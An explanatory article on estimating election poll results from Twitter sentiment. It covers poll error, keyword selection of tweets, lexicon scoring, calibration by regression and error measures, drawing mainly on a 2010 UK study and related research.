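# Estimating election polls from the sentiment of tweets: how the method works and where it fails

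## Polls, tweets and the idea of estimating one from the other

Opinion polls measure support for each political party between elections. They cost money, and outside campaigns they can come days or weeks apart. From 2010, researchers tried to estimate poll results from posts on Twitter, now called X. They collected tweets that mentioned a party, scored them with lists of positive and negative words, and used linear regression to convert the scores into poll percentages. The method is simple, but its estimates can be no better than the polls used to fit the regression.

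### What a voting-intention poll measures

Voting intention is the share of people who tell a pollster they would vote for a party if an election took place now. Most pollsters ask about an election "tomorrow". Lord Ashcroft points out in *Take “voting intention” polls with a pinch of salt* (2026) that anyone can check a poll from the last days of a campaign against the result, but a poll from two years earlier has no result to check against because it asks about an election that never happened.

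Even a perfect poll has sampling error, because it reaches only some of the voters. If half the electorate supports a party and a pollster picks 1,000 people at random, the sample will show between 47% and 53% support 95 times in 100, according to *A Quick Guide for Journalists* (2023) from the British Polling Council, the association of British polling firms. The range comes from the formula $1.96\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, where $p$ is the true share and $n$ is the sample size. With $p = 0.5$ and $n = 1{,}000$, the margin is 3.1 points either way. For a party on 20% it is 2.5 points, and for a party on 50% it is still 2.2 points if the sample doubles to 2,000. Both polls in a comparison have sampling error, so two samples of 1,000 from an unchanged electorate can easily show a party near 50% three or four points apart. The Council advises journalists to believe in a change only when several polls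 show much the same movement.

All this assumes random selection, and pollsters rarely select at random. Most British polls go out over the internet to a panel of people who have agreed to answer questions. The pollster then weights the answers so that groups with too few respondents count for more and groups with too many count for less. Weighting can only correct for characteristics that the pollster knows about. In 2015 the final polls put the Conservatives and Labour on 34% each, but the Conservatives won by 38% to 31%. Sturgis, Baker and colleagues (2016), in *Report of the Inquiry into the 2015 British general election opinion polls*, traced the error mainly to samples with too many Labour supporters. After the inquiry, the British Polling Council required its members to publish a broader warning that a party's true support has a 9 in 10 chance of lying within four points of the poll's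 figure and a 2 in 3 chance of lying within two. The council based the warning on the final polls at every general election since 2001.

### Why pollsters differ

Two firms that interview similar people in the same week can publish different figures because they make different decisions about how to adjust the raw answers. More in Common's *How we calculate voting intention* describes these adjustments for a poll of 6–9 November 2026. Among respondents who named a party, Labour led the Conservatives by 31.0% to 26.5%. Weighting increased the lead from 4.5 points to 6.3. The lead fell to 3.7 points after the firm assigned undecided people to parties and removed people unlikely to vote.

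Other firms make these decisions differently. More in Common keeps people who rate their likelihood of voting at 8 or more out of 10, with a stricter cut for those who did not vote last time. YouGov relies mostly on demographic groups' past turnout, because more people say they will vote than do. Headline figures traditionally leave out people who answer "don't know", so the percentages refer only to those who name a party. If a fifth of the sample is undecided, a party with 40% of those who name a party has 32% of the whole sample. More in Common presses undecided people to choose and models the answers of those who still don't. YouGov uses a statistical model to assign them all, based on the answers of people with similar demographics and past votes.

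A poll's result also depends on the question asked. YouGov takes its headline figure from a second question, about the respondent's own constituency, to account for tactical voting. Croft (2026), in *Why Farage went to war with YouGov*, reported that the firm consistently put Nigel Farage's party, Reform UK, five points lower than the other major pollsters did, and YouGov attributed the gap to the constituency question. Deltapoll (2026), which adds respondents from earlier polls to its latest one to fill gaps in the sample, argues that firms should use different methods because outliers have sometimes been the most accurate final polls.

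Unlike sampling error, a gap of this kind does not shrink with more interviews. It affects any attempt to estimate polls from tweets, because the target polls, which the estimates are fitted to and judged against, reflect their pollster's habits. An estimate that matches one firm's series perfectly may be five points away from another's.

### Why tweets looked attractive

Around 2010, the main arguments for using Twitter were that it was cheaper and faster than polling. In *From Tweets to Polls*, O'Connor, Balasubramanyan and colleagues (2010) put the cost of a standard telephone poll of a thousand people at tens of thousands of dollars. Tweets were public, and a program could download them in bulk. The group gathered a billion from 2008 and 2009, between 100,000 and 7 million for each day. Tweets were limited to 140 characters and averaged 11 words. They offered a reading every day instead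 of once a month, as in a monthly survey, on any subject people were writing about.

Companies had the same idea. During the 2010 British election campaign, social media monitoring firms used algorithms to process online comment in close to real time, and parties and journalists used the results. For *Semantic Polling and the 2010 UK General Election*, O'Loughlin and Anstead interviewed all three groups and found that the techniques were at a very early stage and had shortcomings that were not always explained alongside the published figures.

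The British Polling Council's guide tells journalists to ignore any poll in which anyone can choose to take part, even if many thousands answer. Tweets have the same problem, because people decide for themselves whether to write, about which party and how often. The researchers therefore used past data to fit the relation between tweet scores and poll percentages, rather than treating tweets as a sample of voters. This is called calibration, and it is like adding a scale to an unmarked thermometer by comparing it with a marked one for a few weeks. It can correct for a constant distortion, such as Twitter users always being harsher about Labour than the public is, by the same amount. But if different people start tweeting halfway through the campaign, the old fit no longer applies, and the tweets themselves may not show that anything has changed.

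### Nowcasts and forecasts

A nowcast is an estimate of a quantity's present value from data that arrive sooner than the official measurement, such as an estimate of Tuesday's poll result from Tuesday's tweets. Using the same tweets to estimate a later value, such as next month's poll result or the vote on election day, is a forecast.

Pollsters make the same distinction in their own work. Verian (2025), a British firm, describes its voting-intention figures as showing current opinion rather than predicting the outcome. AAPOR, the American pollsters' association, takes the same position in *Polling Accuracy*. A case from August 2026 shows why they are cautious. A poll taken well before the parliamentary by-election in Clacton gave Farage 73%, and he won 63%. Pack (2026) notes in *Are the polls overestimating support for Reform?* that the poll may have been wrong or voters may have changed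 their minds afterwards, and nobody will ever know which. A tweet-based estimate that misses an election result is ambiguous in the same way. Comparing the estimate with a poll from the same day rules out a later change of opinion, though some of the difference may be the poll's error.

Nowcasts from tweets would help most where polls are scarce, but calibrating them requires many polls. Researchers therefore tested the idea in places and periods with frequent polling, where it was least needed.

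### How to measure a miss

The commonest yardstick is the mean absolute error, or MAE: take the size of each miss, ignore its direction, and average. For estimates $x_i$ and true values $y_i$,

$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}|x_i - y_i|.$$

Sturgis and colleagues found that the final polls in 2015 missed the Conservatives' share by 4.1 points on average, Labour's by 2.5, the Liberal Democrats' by 1.0, UKIP's by 1.4, the Greens' by 1.4 and that of all other parties by 0.9. The MAE is 1.9 points across all six figures and 3.3 for the Conservatives and Labour alone. Polls have little room to miss a small party by many points, so an MAE over many parties looks better than one over the biggest two or three, and the two are not comparable. The final polls at British elections since 1945 have an average error of 2.2 points for the two main parties.

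The root mean square error (RMSE) squares each error before averaging and takes the square root at the end. Four errors of 2 points give an MAE and an RMSE of 2, while three perfect estimates and one error of 8 points give the same MAE but an RMSE of 4. Pack tends to prefer RMSE because it gives large errors more weight.

Correlation, written $r$, measures whether two series rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1. Estimates of 20, 21 and 22% against polls of 30, 32 and 34% have a correlation of exactly 1, even though each estimate is at least ten points too low. A high correlation is a reason to attempt calibration, but it does not show how large the errors will be afterward.

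These numbers need to be compared with a baseline, a prediction that uses no tweets. If a party has averaged 38% in past polls and the next poll gives it 40%, the past average misses by 2 points, so a tweet-based estimate that misses by 3 is no improvement. Such baselines are hard to beat because party support often moves slowly.

The last safeguard is the out-of-sample test, which checks the model on data not used to fit it. A model might miss the 40 polls used to fit it by 1 point on average and the next 20 by 6 points. Only the 6-point error gives an idea of how accurate the model would be on new polls.

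### Two starting points in 2010

Two papers at the same conference in 2010 set the pattern for what followed. O'Connor and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon University, asked whether text could supplement or even replace polling. They used American surveys of consumer confidence, Barack Obama's job approval in 2009 and the 2008 contest between Obama and John McCain. For each day they counted the tweets that contained a topic word, such as "obama", together with a positive or a negative word, and compared the ratio of positive to negative tweets with the polls. They also compared the polls with tweets from earlier days, to see whether the ratio changed before the polls did. They expected to misread many individual tweets and relied on the errors cancelling out over thousands of them. As they acknowledged, the errors don't cancel out if they are related to opinion, for instance if the word list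 works badly for the dialect of one group of voters.

Tumasjan, Sprenger and colleagues (2010), in *Predicting Elections with Twitter*, examined whether people used Twitter to debate politics, whether tweets reflected political sentiment offline, and whether activity on Twitter could predict how popular parties were. They used 104,003 tweets from 13 August to 19 September 2009 that named a party in the German parliament or one of its leading politicians. For the prediction, they ignored sentiment and compared each party's share of mentions with its share of the vote on 27 September, measuring the error as mean absolute error (MAE). They were predicting an election result, and they needed no calibration because a share of mentions is already a percentage. Other researchers later disputed the comparison.

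### The UK 2010 study

In *On voting intentions inference from Twitter content* (2012), Vasileios Lampos, a computer scientist at the University of Bristol, selected tweets by party and politician names, as the Munich group had done, and fitted their sentiment to polls by regression, as the Carnegie Mellon group had done. The study covered three parties, the Conservatives, Labour and the Liberal Democrats, rather than the two candidates in the American election series. It used 68 YouGov voting-intention polls from January to May 2010, before the UK general election of 6 May. Nearly all of them covered two days of interviewing, and towards election day a new one came out every day. The polls predate a change in YouGov's method and do not use its present constituency question.

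The collection contained more than 50 million tweets from the same months. About 300,000 of them concerned the three parties, roughly 100,000 for each, which averages to about 1,500 tweets per party for each of the 68 polls. That is similar to a poll's sample size, but it counts tweets, not people, and there were far fewer tweets in January than in late April.

Lampos calls the work preliminary and says it needs testing on other data. He also doubts the polls, noting that pollsters' figures quite often differ from one another by more than his best model's average error. It is therefore unclear what a close match with YouGov would prove.

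The method has six steps. First, a keyword query, which is a list of names and phrases for each party, selects the tweets. Second, a lexicon, which is a list of words with positive and negative weights, gives each tweet a positive and a negative total. Third, the researcher may drop unclear tweets, whose two totals almost cancel, and combines the rest into one sentiment score per party for the one or two days of each poll. Fourth, least squares, which picks the line with the smallest sum of squared errors, fits each party's scores to its poll percentages and yields a weight that turns new scores into estimates of voting intention. Fifth, normalisation rescales the three estimates so that they add up to 100%. Sixth, the researcher compares the estimates with polls left out of the fitting.

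## Selecting tweets by keyword

A keyword query is a crude filter, and later steps can't correct its errors. It can miss relevant tweets, which then never get a score, and it can keep irrelevant ones, whose positive and negative words then count towards a party like any others.

### The UK 2010 query

Lampos made his lists by hand, with some help in picking the most influential politicians. They contain 52 terms for the Conservatives, 57 for Labour and 62 for the Liberal Democrats. Most are politicians' names. The others are party names, hashtags such as "#tory", and pairs of a leader's surname and another word, such as "vote Brown" and "debate Clegg". Roughly one in 170 tweets in the collection matched a term.

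A single word matches only if the capitals match too. "Labour" keeps tweets with "Labour" and skips those with "labour", which removes most talk of labour costs and labour pains. Terms of two or more words work differently. Capitals don't matter, and neither does the order of the words or the distance between them, so "Theresa May" matches any tweet that contains both "theresa" and "may". Here is what these rules do to some invented tweets:

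| Tweet | Kept for | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| I'm voting Labour | Labour | "Labour" is a term |
| i'm voting labour | no party | lower-case "labour" counts only alongside "vote" or "party" |
| I'm voting Tory | no party | the list has "vote Tory" and "#Tory" but not "Tory" |
| Cameron was hopeless tonight | no party | "Cameron" counts only alongside "David", "vote", "debate", "leader" or "president" |
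| Conservative estimate: two hours in this queue | Conservatives | "Conservative" is a term |
| Theresa may come on Sunday | Conservatives | "Theresa May" |
| Alan Duncan is backing Boris Johnson | Conservatives and Labour | both men were Conservatives, but "Alan Johnson" is a Labour term |
| Great debate, Clegg beat Cameron and Brown | all three | "debate Clegg", "debate Cameron", "debate Brown" |

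Missing some tweets does little harm if they resemble the ones kept. The query drops both "I'm voting Tory" and "I'm not voting Tory", so the losses may balance out. But it drops far more tweets from people who never use capitals, and they may well differ in age and politics from people who do.

A few terms begin with a space, such as " tories" and " TORIES". Without the space, the search would presumably have found "tories" inside "stories" and "factories", so the program seems to have looked for strings of letters rather than whole words. If it did, terms without the space could also match parts of other words. For example, "Tom Watson", the name of a Labour MP, could match a tweet about seeing Emma Watson's new film tomorrow, because "tomorrow" contains "tom".

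Capitalised party names are also used in other countries' politics. Ireland and New Zealand have Labour parties, Canada and Australia have Liberal ones, and many Americans call themselves conservatives. On 19 January 2010, two weeks into the study period, the Republican Scott Brown won a Senate election in Massachusetts. Any tweet urging people to vote for Brown in that race matches the Labour query. Lampos describes no filter on where users lived, and even if all 50 million tweets came from Britain, some Britons will have written about the Massachusetts race.

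Gayo-Avello (2012), in *A meta-analysis of state-of-the-art electoral prediction from Twitter data*, reviewed nine studies and found only two that restricted the tweets to users in the place holding the election. For German and Dutch elections, the language of a tweet helps show where its author lives, because most people who tweet in Dutch about Dutch parties live in the Netherlands. English doesn't help in this way. A location filter drops users who give no valid location and citizens abroad who can vote, but keeps residents who can't vote, such as 15-year-olds. Fake accounts are another problem, and none of the nine studies removed them.

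Tweets that name two parties cause errors that are harder to fix. "Labour wrecked the economy, so I'll vote Conservative" matches the keywords for both parties. The word list used for scoring doesn't distinguish which party a word describes, so both parties get the same score from a tweet that attacks one and supports the other. Such tweets make the parties' scores more similar. They probably became more common in April 2010, when the party leaders met in Britain's first televised election debates, and if so, a relation between sentiment and polls fitted on winter tweets might no longer hold. Dropping every tweet that matches both parties' keywords would avoid the error, but it would also remove the tweets in which people compare the parties directly.

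For the next British election, Di Fatta, Reade and colleagues (2015), in *Big Social Data and Political Sentiment*, built a query that handles ambiguous words better. They kept every tweet with one of about 30 unambiguous terms, such as "voteukip", unless it also contained a rejected term, such as "Clinton", "USA" or "Canada". Up to ten ambiguous terms, including "labour", "greens" and "Cameron", counted only if the tweet also contained one of about 50 context terms and no rejected term. "Cameron" was ambiguous because of Cameron Dallas, an 18-year-old star of the video service Vine, who had 4.6 million Twitter followers when the prime minister had fewer than a million. The group adjusted the terms during the first days of collection to balance missing relevant tweets against letting in irrelevant ones. The final rules would still exclude some relevant tweets, such as a British one comparing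 the NHS with hospitals in the USA.

### Names chosen with hindsight

Some of the politicians in the UK 2010 query were not yet in Parliament during the campaign. *Full list of Lib Dem MPs* (2010), from the party supporters' website Lib Dem Voice, marks ten MPs as newly elected in May 2010. Four of them are in the query: Julian Huppert, Duncan Hames, Tessa Munt and Michael Crockart, who also appears as "Mike". The query's Labour list includes Stella Creasy, whom *Who's-who guide to new MPs with children's sector interest* (Puffett, 2010) counts among that year's new MPs, and Chuka Umunna and Luciana Berger, who first won their seats at the same election.

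Nobody knew in January which of them would win, although all of them were candidates before the vote and a researcher could in principle have listed them then. Lib Dem Voice also names eight sitting MPs who lost their seats, and the query includes only one of them, Lembit Öpik. This is weaker evidence, because the query also leaves out re-elected MPs such as David Laws. Still, the lists almost certainly date from after the vote.

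The effect on the estimates is probably tiny, since few people can have been tweeting about Julian Huppert in February 2010. The trouble is that the out-of-sample test is not entirely clean, because the query is part of the model and whoever drew it up knew how the election had ended. (It also contains a slip of the ordinary kind: the MP for Lewes, Norman Baker, appears as "Norman Backer", so tweets that spell his name correctly don't match.)

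Gayo-Avello points out that all nine early studies were written after the elections they covered, so even the successful ones describe how somebody could have predicted the result.

### "Jobs", "job" and "economy"

The choice of a single keyword can determine whether tweet sentiment correlates noticeably with survey results. O'Connor and colleagues compared the sentiment of tweets with Gallup's economic confidence index, which is based on two daily survey questions about the economy. For tweets containing "jobs", the ratio of positive to negative messages, averaged over 15 days, correlated with the index at $r = 0.73$. The correlation was 0.10 for "job" and 0.07 for "economy", probably the most obvious keyword.

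The group read some of the matching tweets to find out why, but their sentiment detector made so many mistakes on single messages that they couldn't tell. One guess is that "job" turns up in phrases like "good job", where the praise has nothing to do with employment, but that would not explain the result for "economy". They warned about stemming, the common practice of cutting words back to a shared root before searching, because it would have merged "job" with "jobs" and ruined the one series that worked.

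With three words, it is easy to report all three results, as they did. With many possible words and few polls, a researcher who tries one query after another and keeps the best will eventually find a good fit by luck. The UK 2010 query has 171 terms, and the study's 68 polls are far too few to show which combination works best. Lampos gives no figures for how adding or removing a term changes the results. He says future work should measure each keyword's influence and choose the set by algorithm, which would need many more polls or a separate election to check the choice.

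### The collection window

Researchers also have to choose when to start and stop collecting tweets. Among the nine studies in Gayo-Avello's review, the shortest collection lasted one week and the longest three years. O'Connor's group used ten months of tweets before the 2008 American election. Almost all the studies stopped collecting the day before the vote. The exception was the German study by Tumasjan, Sprenger and colleagues, which stopped a week before it.

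The published mean absolute error there was 1.65 points, but it depended on the stopping date. Gayo-Avello reports that when Jungherr and colleagues repeated the count with other time windows, the error ranged from 1.51 to 3.34 points, and was 2.13 with a window that ran up to the election. A longer or later window was not reliably better. Researchers who used a single week for several American races in 2010 called some of them correctly and others wrongly. Gayo-Avello concludes that the effect of the window is unclear and that researchers should justify the one they choose. I think that justification is more convincing if they give it before they see the result.

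The choice of dates is more limited for a nowcast, because the tweets should come from the one or two days when the pollster was interviewing. A short window keeps out old opinions, but it also leaves fewer tweets and makes each estimate more sensitive to events on those days.

The data can also have gaps on days when people tweet most about the parties. Di Fatta's group used Twitter's live stream, which delivered at most 1% of the site's worldwide traffic. On most days they lost little or nothing, but on 2 April 2015, the day of the seven-party leaders' debate, they recorded 772,763 tweets and missed another 175,959, or 18.5% of the total. On polling day they missed 5.7%.

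### One query or one per party

Suppose 1,000 people tweeted about an election this week, 600 of them about party A, 350 about party B and 50 about party C, and a researcher can collect only 150 tweets. If the researcher runs a separate query for each party, with a limit of 50 tweets each, a third of the sample will be about party C, although only 5% of the people tweeted about it. A single query for "A or B or C" would return about 90 tweets about A, 52 about B and 8 about C.

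Cerina (2025) recommends the joint query in *PoSSUM*, a method that uses a large language model to infer X users' views from their posts. People who tweet about a party are more likely than others to support it, so separate queries recruit too many supporters of small parties. Statisticians call this selecting on the dependent variable, which means choosing people by the thing you want to measure. Cerina notes that separate queries find each party's supporters very efficiently and are usable if the researcher can correct for the over-sampling afterwards.

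The UK 2010 study also used a separate keyword list for each party, but this distorted its estimates less. Lampos used the mood of the tweets about each party, not their number, so 100,000 tweets about the Liberal Democrats did not by themselves raise the party's figure. However, each party's score comes from a different group of writers, and the most devoted or most hostile people may dominate some groups more than others.

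### Choosing people instead of words

Researchers can avoid keywords by following a fixed set of users and collecting everything they post. Lampos, Preoţiuc-Pietro and Cohn (2013) did this in *A user-centric model of voting intention from Social Media*, a year after the UK 2010 study, on the grounds that earlier methods needed very careful filtering because most posts have nothing to do with politics. Political scientists picked about 1,100 accounts for Austria. The British panel had about 42,000 users, spread over the regions in proportion to population. The regression then selected users and words and gave the rest a weight of zero.

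In Britain the best version had a root mean square error of 1.48 points, against 1.69 for the average of past polls. In Austria its error was 1.44, against 1.47 for repeating the last poll. The gain was modest in Britain and close to nothing in Austria. But an ordinary linear model had an error of 3.07 on the British data, so learning which users and words to drop clearly helped.

A panel chosen by experts contains people who write about politics constantly and are unlike most voters. A random panel is closer to the general public, but most of its tweets are about other subjects, and the researcher has to collect them all. Some studies combine a panel with a keyword search. In Singapore in 2011, Skoric and colleagues followed 13,000 politically engaged users and then searched their tweets for party and candidate names.

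Cerina looks for less political people in another way. Half of the planned sample comes from the joint political query, and the other half comes from queries on randomly chosen trending topics, with an equal quota for each topic. Someone who posted about a football match can then enter the pool, and the language model is used to infer that person's politics from their profile and recent posts. Cerina says the even split is arbitrary. It worked well in the United States but might need changing elsewhere. The trending queries still reach only people who post, and most voters don't post.

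### Getting tweets from X in 2026

O'Connor's group collected its billion tweets through Twitter's API, the interface through which software requests data, and from a live feed of a roughly uniform sample of public messages. Collecting that many would be expensive today. In 2024 Cerina paid $100 a month for 10,000 tweets on the basic plan, which could search only the previous seven days. By early 2026 the two flat-rate plans cost $200 and $5,000 (Duong, 2026, *X replaces its $200 entry-level API plan with a pay-per-use model*). In February 2026 X began charging by use and in effect ended free access, except for apps that serve the public good (Roboin, 2026, *X shifts API to Pay-Per-Use; free plan effectively discontinued*).

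X lists a price of half a cent for each post read and one cent for each user profile, so 10,000 tweets now cost $50, half the 2024 price. The 300,000 tweets in the UK 2010 study would cost $1,500, or about $22 for each of its 68 polls, far less than a telephone survey. Looking up who wrote them would cost up to $3,000 more. Prices may differ for searches of the full archive, which a study of a past election would need.

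Collecting a broad set of tweets has become expensive. The 50 million tweets that Lampos filtered would cost $250,000, and at the monthly cap of 3 million posts they would take 17 months to download. Anyone who needs more than the cap allows has to negotiate an Enterprise contract, which X prices individually. Researchers on a small budget therefore run the query on X's side and pay only for the matches. They still pay for false matches such as "Theresa may come on Sunday", and they never see the tweets the query missed. If they try a different list of words, they pay again for every new tweet it returns.

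Article 40(12) of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, requires the largest platforms to give some researchers free access to publicly available data. According to the European Commission (2025), researchers must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, handle personal data securely, and need the data for a project on "systemic risks", which include harm to elections. They apply directly to the platform.

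X has resisted giving researchers access to its data. In December 2025 the European Commission fined it €120 million, including €40 million for failures over that access. X is contesting the fine, with the support of the US government. In February 2026 a Berlin court ordered X to give the group Democracy Reporting International access without quotas until the end of June, to study risks around the Hungarian elections (Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering, *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data*, 2026). In July the Commission accepted a plan under which X will give eligible researchers free data, process applications faster and stop forbidding them by contract to scrape (automatically copy) public pages. X has six months to carry out the plan (European Commission, *Commission accepts X's action plan to comply with Digital Services Act*, 2026).

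It is uncertain how much data this will produce. Bekavac and Palmieri (2026) point out in *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access* that X promises "appropriate volumes" without defining them, and that it can still block scrapers by technical means after dropping a contractual ban on scraping.

The law may not help a repeat of the UK 2010 study. According to *Data Access for Researchers under the Digital Services Act*, researchers anywhere in the world can apply, but the geographical scope of their research is limited. A British team could ask for data on risks to a German election, but a nowcast of British voting intention concerns a country outside the EU and measures opinion rather than risk, so the team would most likely have to pay X's ordinary prices.

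## Scoring sentiment with word lists

Once the query has selected the tweets about a party, each tweet needs a score for how favourable it is. Most early studies used a lexicon, or word list. A program looks up every word of the tweet in the list and adds up the results. This takes almost no labour, so a single researcher could score 300,000 tweets. But the program ignores how the words fit together.

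### One tweet by hand

Take the invented tweet "Great answer from Nick Clegg, not the usual kind of excuse", which the UK 2010 query would keep for the Liberal Democrats. Suppose the lexicon contains three of its words, with these weights, also invented:

| Word | Positive weight | Negative weight |
|---|---|---|
| great | 0.6 | 0 |
| kind | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| excuse | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Total | 1.0 | 0.5 |

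The positive total is 0.5 higher, so the tweet counts as favourable. That is correct, but partly by luck. "Kind" adds to the positive total as if it meant "friendly", and "excuse" adds to the negative total although the writer says Clegg didn't make one. "Not a great answer from Nick Clegg, the usual kind of excuse" contains the same three words and gets the same score.

### Three ways of choosing the weights

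Lampos took his weights from SentiWordNet 3.0. It builds on WordNet, a database that groups English words into sets of synonyms, one set for each meaning. An automatic procedure rated each set for how positive, negative and neutral it is. A word with several meanings therefore has several ratings, and the researcher must choose which to use.

In his simplest version, Lampos averaged each word's weights over all parts of speech. "Kind" is positive as an adjective and neutral as a noun, so it counts as mildly positive wherever it appears. He expected averaging to help because the programs that tag parts of speech are trained on formal text and might make mistakes on tweets. He also used stemming, so that "excuse" and "excuses" share an entry, and dropped stems whose positive and negative weights were equal. He ignored tweets with no listed words.

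His next version used a tagger from Stanford University and took only the weights for the part of speech it identified. If the tagger marks "kind" as a noun, the word adds nothing and the Clegg tweet scores 0.7 against 0.4. This is more precise when the tagger is right, but a wrong tag makes the program apply the wrong weights in full instead of diluting them in an average. Lampos thought a tagger might work better on political tweets than on casual ones because political tweets are better written.

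The most elaborate version kept the tagger and added synonyms. When a tweet contained a word from WordNet's core list of 5,000 terms, the program attached the word's synonyms to the tweet and scored them too. Suppose it adds "outstanding" (0.5 positive) for "great" and "alibi" (0.1 negative) for "excuse". The Clegg tweet then scores 1.2 against 0.5. Lampos expected an improvement because tweets are so short that a few more words might make their leaning clearer, and because a word missing from SentiWordNet might have a synonym that was included, which would let the program score more tweets.

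The added synonyms depend only on words already in the tweet, so they contain no new information about what its writer thinks. This step in effect adds the weights of each core word's synonyms to its own in the lexicon. Words with many synonyms gain the most weight, whether or not they reveal political opinion. Even so, this version came closest to the polls, with an average error of about 4 points, compared with 11 for the averaged weights and 23 for tagging alone. Lampos did not check the scores against human readings of the tweets, so it is unclear whether the synonyms made the scores more accurate or just easier to fit to the polls.

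### Counting words without weights

O'Connor and colleagues used a simpler rule. They took a list of about 1,600 positive and 1,200 negative words from OpinionFinder, a program for detecting opinions in text. They counted a tweet as positive if it contained any positive word and negative if it contained any negative word, so a tweet could be both. The list distinguishes strong words from weak ones, but they ignored the difference. Counting words instead of tweets gave similar results because tweets are so short.

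The researchers found many mistakes in the matches. The list marks the noun "will", as in "the will to win", as weakly positive. Because the program had no part-of-speech tagger, it also matched the verb and counted thousands of tweets about the future as positive. It would have counted "McCain will raise your taxes" as positive, for example. Removing "will" and several other troublesome words by hand had little effect, perhaps because these words were about as common on one day as on the next. The list also missed a great deal because it was made for well-written English, while many tweets used slang, odd spellings and emoticons.

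### How often the scores are right

Chung and Mustafaraj (2011), in *Can Collective Sentiment Expressed on Twitter Predict Political Elections?*, tested a word list against tweets labelled by hand. They used 2,325 tweets about the January 2010 Massachusetts Senate race between Scott Brown and Martha Coakley, each from a different user who gave Massachusetts as their location. They labelled each tweet as supporting a candidate, opposing one or neutral, then scored the tweets with the OpinionFinder list, treating support as positive and opposition as negative. The published counts add up to only 2,217 tweets, and the scores matched the hand labels for 41.41% of those. Labelling all of them positive would have been right 45% of the time.

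OpinionFinder's accuracy was low partly because its word list covered less than 40% of the data. SentiWordNet raised the coverage to 80% but the accuracy only to 47.19%. It classified supportive tweets much more accurately than opposing ones, scoring 711 of 1,030 supportive tweets as positive but only 176 of 580 opposing tweets as negative. It scored 253 of the opposing tweets as positive. Some errors occurred because the lexicon listed "glad" and "won" as negative. In a tweet hoping for Coakley's defeat, the program missed "hoping" and "loses" because it hadn't reduced them to their stems. It also counted "possible" and "really" as positive in a tweet whose writer could not believe that Massachusetts had chosen Brown.

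Gayo-Avello (2011), in *Don't Turn Social Media Into Another 'Literary Digest' Poll*, tested whether a word list could tell how individual people had voted. About 2,000 Twitter users in his collection had announced their vote in the 2008 presidential election with the hashtag #twitvote. He scored their tweets about the candidates with the OpinionFinder list and assigned each user to the candidate with the better score. Of the users he assigned to Barack Obama, 88.8% had voted for Obama, but only 17.7% of those he assigned to John McCain had voted for McCain.

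The figure for Obama is less impressive than it looks, because 86.6% of these users voted for him. Assigning votes at random in the right proportions would have correctly classified 86.6% of the supposed Obama voters, 13.4% of the supposed McCain voters and 76.8% of users overall. The word list classified only 61.9% of users correctly. The published percentages imply that it assigned about 38% of the users to McCain, nearly three times his real share. A more elaborate method that accounted for negations such as "not" did worse, classifying 50.6% of users correctly.

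Word lists can also misclassify organised propaganda. In *How (Not) To Predict Elections*, Metaxas, Mustafaraj and Gayo-Avello scored 925 tweets from a coordinated smear campaign against Coakley. The program counted 369 as positive about her, 344 as negative and 212 as neutral.

### Sarcasm, headlines and other people's failings

A lexicon cannot detect sarcasm, because sarcasm can use the same words as sincere praise. "Another brilliant night for Gordon Brown, just brilliant" scores as strongly positive for Labour. In *Stance and Sentiment in Tweets*, Mohammad, Sobhani and Kiritchenko (2016) gave the people labelling tweets a separate category for sarcasm and ridicule, because someone who mocks a politician may be in a positive mood while holding a negative opinion.

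Headlines cause a different error. "David Cameron promises help for victims of violent crime" contains no opinion of Cameron, but "victims", "violent" and "crime" all lower the Conservatives' score. Many people post headlines without comment, so bad news can lower the score of whichever party the headlines mention. This affects a party in government more, because its ministers have to respond to disasters. Alan Johnson, Home Secretary in early 2010, was on the Labour keyword list, so a tweet about a terrorism arrest that named him would have counted against Labour.

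Sometimes the tweet does contain an opinion, but about somebody else. One of Mohammad's example tweets calls Jeb Bush the only sane candidate in the Republican field. Its writer almost certainly opposes Donald Trump but doesn't name him. In Mohammad and colleagues' collection of more than 4,000 tweets on five subjects, about a third expressed an opinion about something other than the subject annotators were asked to judge. The share was 27% among tweets against the subject and only 5% among tweets in favour of it. People often oppose a politician by praising a rival, which a word list cannot recognise as opposition.

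### Do the errors cancel out?

O'Connor's group relied on their program's errors cancelling out over thousands of tweets. Whether this works depends on what kind of errors they are. Suppose 1,000 people tweet about a party, 600 favourably and 400 with hostility, and a program sorts the tweets into positive and negative:

| Errors | Favourable tweets scored positive | Hostile tweets scored positive | Total scored positive |
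|---|---|---|---|
| none | 600 | 0 | 600 |
| 60 tweets of each kind | 540 | 60 | 600 |
| 20% of each kind | 480 | 80 | 560 |
| 20% of the favourable, 40% of the hostile | 480 | 160 | 640 |

If the program makes 60 mistakes in each direction, it misclassifies 120 tweets but gets the total exactly right. O'Connor's group had this case in mind. Accuracy on single tweets can therefore be a poor guide to the accuracy of the total. A program that made only 80 mistakes, all of them hostile tweets scored as positive, would classify more tweets correctly but put the total at 680.

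If 600 of 1,000 tweets are favourable and the program misreads 20% of each kind, it counts 560 as favourable, because there are more favourable tweets to misread. If the number of favourable tweets then fell to 400, the program would count 440, so a real fall of 20 percentage points would look like a fall of 12. Calibration can correct this, as long as the program shrinks every change by the same proportion.

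Now suppose another party, just as popular, attracts more sarcasm, so that the program misreads 40% of its hostile tweets. It scores 640 and appears to be well ahead. Fitting each party to the polls separately can allow for a constant difference like this. But if sarcasm increases halfway through a campaign, after a bad debate performance, a party's score could go from 560 to 640 although nobody has changed their mind. A model fitted on the earlier weeks would show this as a 13-point rise in the share of favourable tweets.

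A larger sample doesn't help with this. With 1,500 independent tweets for each poll, about the average in the UK 2010 study, chance alone would move the positive share by up to about 2.5 points either way. With 100,000 tweets, the chance variation would fall to 0.3 points, but the 8-point jump from the extra sarcasm would remain.

The Massachusetts data show how much this can matter. Metaxas and colleagues labelled 2,259 tweets from the race by hand and published how the word list scored each type. The next table adds up their counts for the tweets that supported or opposed a candidate. The net figure is the positive or supporting tweets minus the negative or opposing ones, as a percentage of all the tweets in the row:

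| Candidate | Supporting | Opposing | Net, by hand | Scored positive | Scored negative | Net, by word list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brown | 515 | 350 | +19% | 340 | 121 | +25% |
| Coakley | 525 | 242 | +37% | 310 | 139 | +22% |

Human readers found Coakley well ahead in these tweets, but the word list put Brown slightly ahead. The word list missed most of the hostility to both candidates. Because more of it was aimed at Brown, he gained more from the mistakes. Brown won the election, so a researcher who compared only the final estimate with the result would have thought that the word list worked.

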